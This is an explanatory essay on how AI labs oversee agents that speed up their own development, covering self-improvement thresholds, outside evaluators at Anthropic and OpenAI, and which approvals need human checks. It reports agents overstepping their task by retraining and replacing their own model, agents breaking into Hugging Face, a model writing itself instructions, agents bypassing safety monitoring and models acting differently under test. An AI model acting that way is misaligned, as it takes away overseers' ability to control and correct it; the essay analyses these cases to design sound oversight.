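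The estimate matters because Anthropic has tied stronger precautions to a threshold. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything in its own AI development by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks they have. The data alone won't settle this, because the central estimate is 1.9 and the uncertainty is wide, so it matters who decides. OpenAI makes a similar judgement about its own models, and its *GPT-5.6 August Update* concluded that neither of the models it covered reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

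### When a repair replaces the agent's own model

An agent can change its successor even when its job isn't research. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports a test by Irregular, an AI security lab, in which an agent was supposed to fix an app. The agent retrained and replaced the model that the app used, although nobody had told it to switch models. The same model also ran the agent, so the agent had changed itself.

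One test doesn't show how often this would happen, but it exposes a weakness in approval rules based on the type of task. Fixing an app seems like routine work that an agent might approve, while replacing the model behind the agent should need a person's approval. In this test, a single change did both. A deployment service could catch such a change by refusing any change to a model that runs an agent unless a person has approved the new version. Running the agent on a separate model, which it has no permission to change, would be simpler still.

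In a more deliberate experiment, researchers let a model edit its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, and then had to submit the edit or withdraw it. The model therefore gave its successor the first approval. In one set of eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised it by 4 points, and the third by only half a point, which could be chance.

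The researchers could tell the useful edits from the doubtful one because they had kept those 490 problems away from the model. The problems covered only mathematics, so they couldn't show whether an edit had changed the model's behaviour in other areas. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed and has no known replication. Its authors want a person to approve every model made this way.

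Researchers can let an agent change its own improvement process and still keep part of the experiment fixed. The Decoder article *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes agents that can rewrite the mechanism that generates new versions of them. In an earlier system, people wrote that mechanism and it never changed. The researchers kept the surrounding evolutionary process fixed, which tests the variants and saves the successful ones. If an agent could also edit the scoring, a higher score would no longer be good evidence of improvement.

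### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have a safety case before starting a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes six further incidents in tests, including one in which a model wrote itself unrelated instructions.

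The timing is sensible because a company may start using a model for its own research well before release. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the argument has to rest on results from earlier models and on limits that will hold whatever the new model is like, such as its permissions, its monitoring and the conditions for stopping the run.

If AI agents write a monitor to detect agents tampering with training data, test it and draft the safety case, a fault they all miss could pass through every stage. The claim that the monitor would notice tampering would be much stronger if outsiders planted examples and counted how many it found. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design of this kind, in which outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. It warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators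 lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### What became of the pledges to admit outside evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators deep access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this with "employee-like access". These evaluators work inside the company and can examine models during training, when agents may already be using them. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving this access.

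CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and its own practices, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

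OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their work:

| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) |
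| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests leave out |
| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find faults |

These are good subjects because each concerns a check that approval of a later model may depend on. The access is narrower than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that such arrangements have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI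 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment, which seems right on the reported terms.

Such access proved useful in an earlier pilot, when researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI in July and August and found several new weaknesses in its monitoring of agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

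The reported terms cover what outside evaluators may see and publish, so even when evaluators have full access, the company still decides whether to train or use the next model. It also chooses its evaluators. A critical report can make a bad decision embarrassing, but it can't stop a training run the way a failed check stops a merge.

### Which approvals need something outside the loop

Requiring a person for every experiment would waste attention on mistakes that later checks can find. The approvals that most need an outside basis are those that affect the later checks themselves:

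| Decision | What it could weaken | What should be outside the agents' control |
|---|---|---|
| Change the tests a new model must pass | The standard for every later model | A person's approval, and some test questions that agents never see |
| Change a monitor or an agent's permissions | The company's ability to notice misbehaviour | Approval by a person who isn't directing the work |
| Start a large training run | Safeguards that must work before anyone can test the new model | A named person's decision, based on claims that outsiders have tested |
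| Let a new model review code or lead research | The next round of approvals | Faults planted by people, and human review of a random sample |
| Run an ordinary experiment | Usually only that experiment | Fixed limits on data, computing power and access |

A second model is not necessarily an outside check, because it may share the first one's errors, especially if the first helped to train it. An older model that agents can't change is useful for comparison, but it may not be able to interpret what a more capable successor is doing.

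The obvious objection to human approval is that people are too slow. Anthropic finished training two unreleased models between August and October, the same months in which METR carried out an 11-week study of the speed of progress. A safety review could take more or less time than that study. But if each model helps to build the next one faster, there is less time to check each one. An 11-week review would take up about 42% of a six-month interval between models and 85% of a three-month interval. If models were two months apart, the next one would be ready before the review ended.

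Automated checks can also cover far more activity than people can. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests. It caught every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others they had not. This is good evidence for running such a monitor, but it doesn't show how much both the monitor and the employees missed. OpenAI's guidance for outside developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that monitoring can miss problems and recommends human approval for consequential actions.

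Automated checks may well be the only ones fast enough to examine every action, and they can still be independent of the agents if agents have no power to change them. For example, a program can block any job that lacks a monitor in under a second, while a change to the program itself waits a day for a person to approve it. Gulf News' *OpenAI reveals how its own AI agents bypassed safety monitoring* reports that after the October incidents, OpenAI updated its automated code review to block attempts to turn off monitoring. OpenAI also plans to automatically terminate jobs that don't meet its safety conditions. The value of both measures depends on whether an agent can edit the reviewer or the conditions.

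A fixed check also becomes outdated, because new models can do things that old tests don't cover. A model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. People will need help from AI to write new checks. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and repaired a known fault in a small model by editing its weights. Some researchers hope such methods could reveal misbehaviour in future models, but so far they have worked only on models thousands of times smaller than Astra.

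When a necessary check takes longer than training the next model, a company can keep the new model out of research and review work until the check is finished. The company can still test the model in isolation. Waiting slows the company down, and competitors may not wait, so the people who decide when a check is finished shouldn't be the ones under pressure to start the next run.
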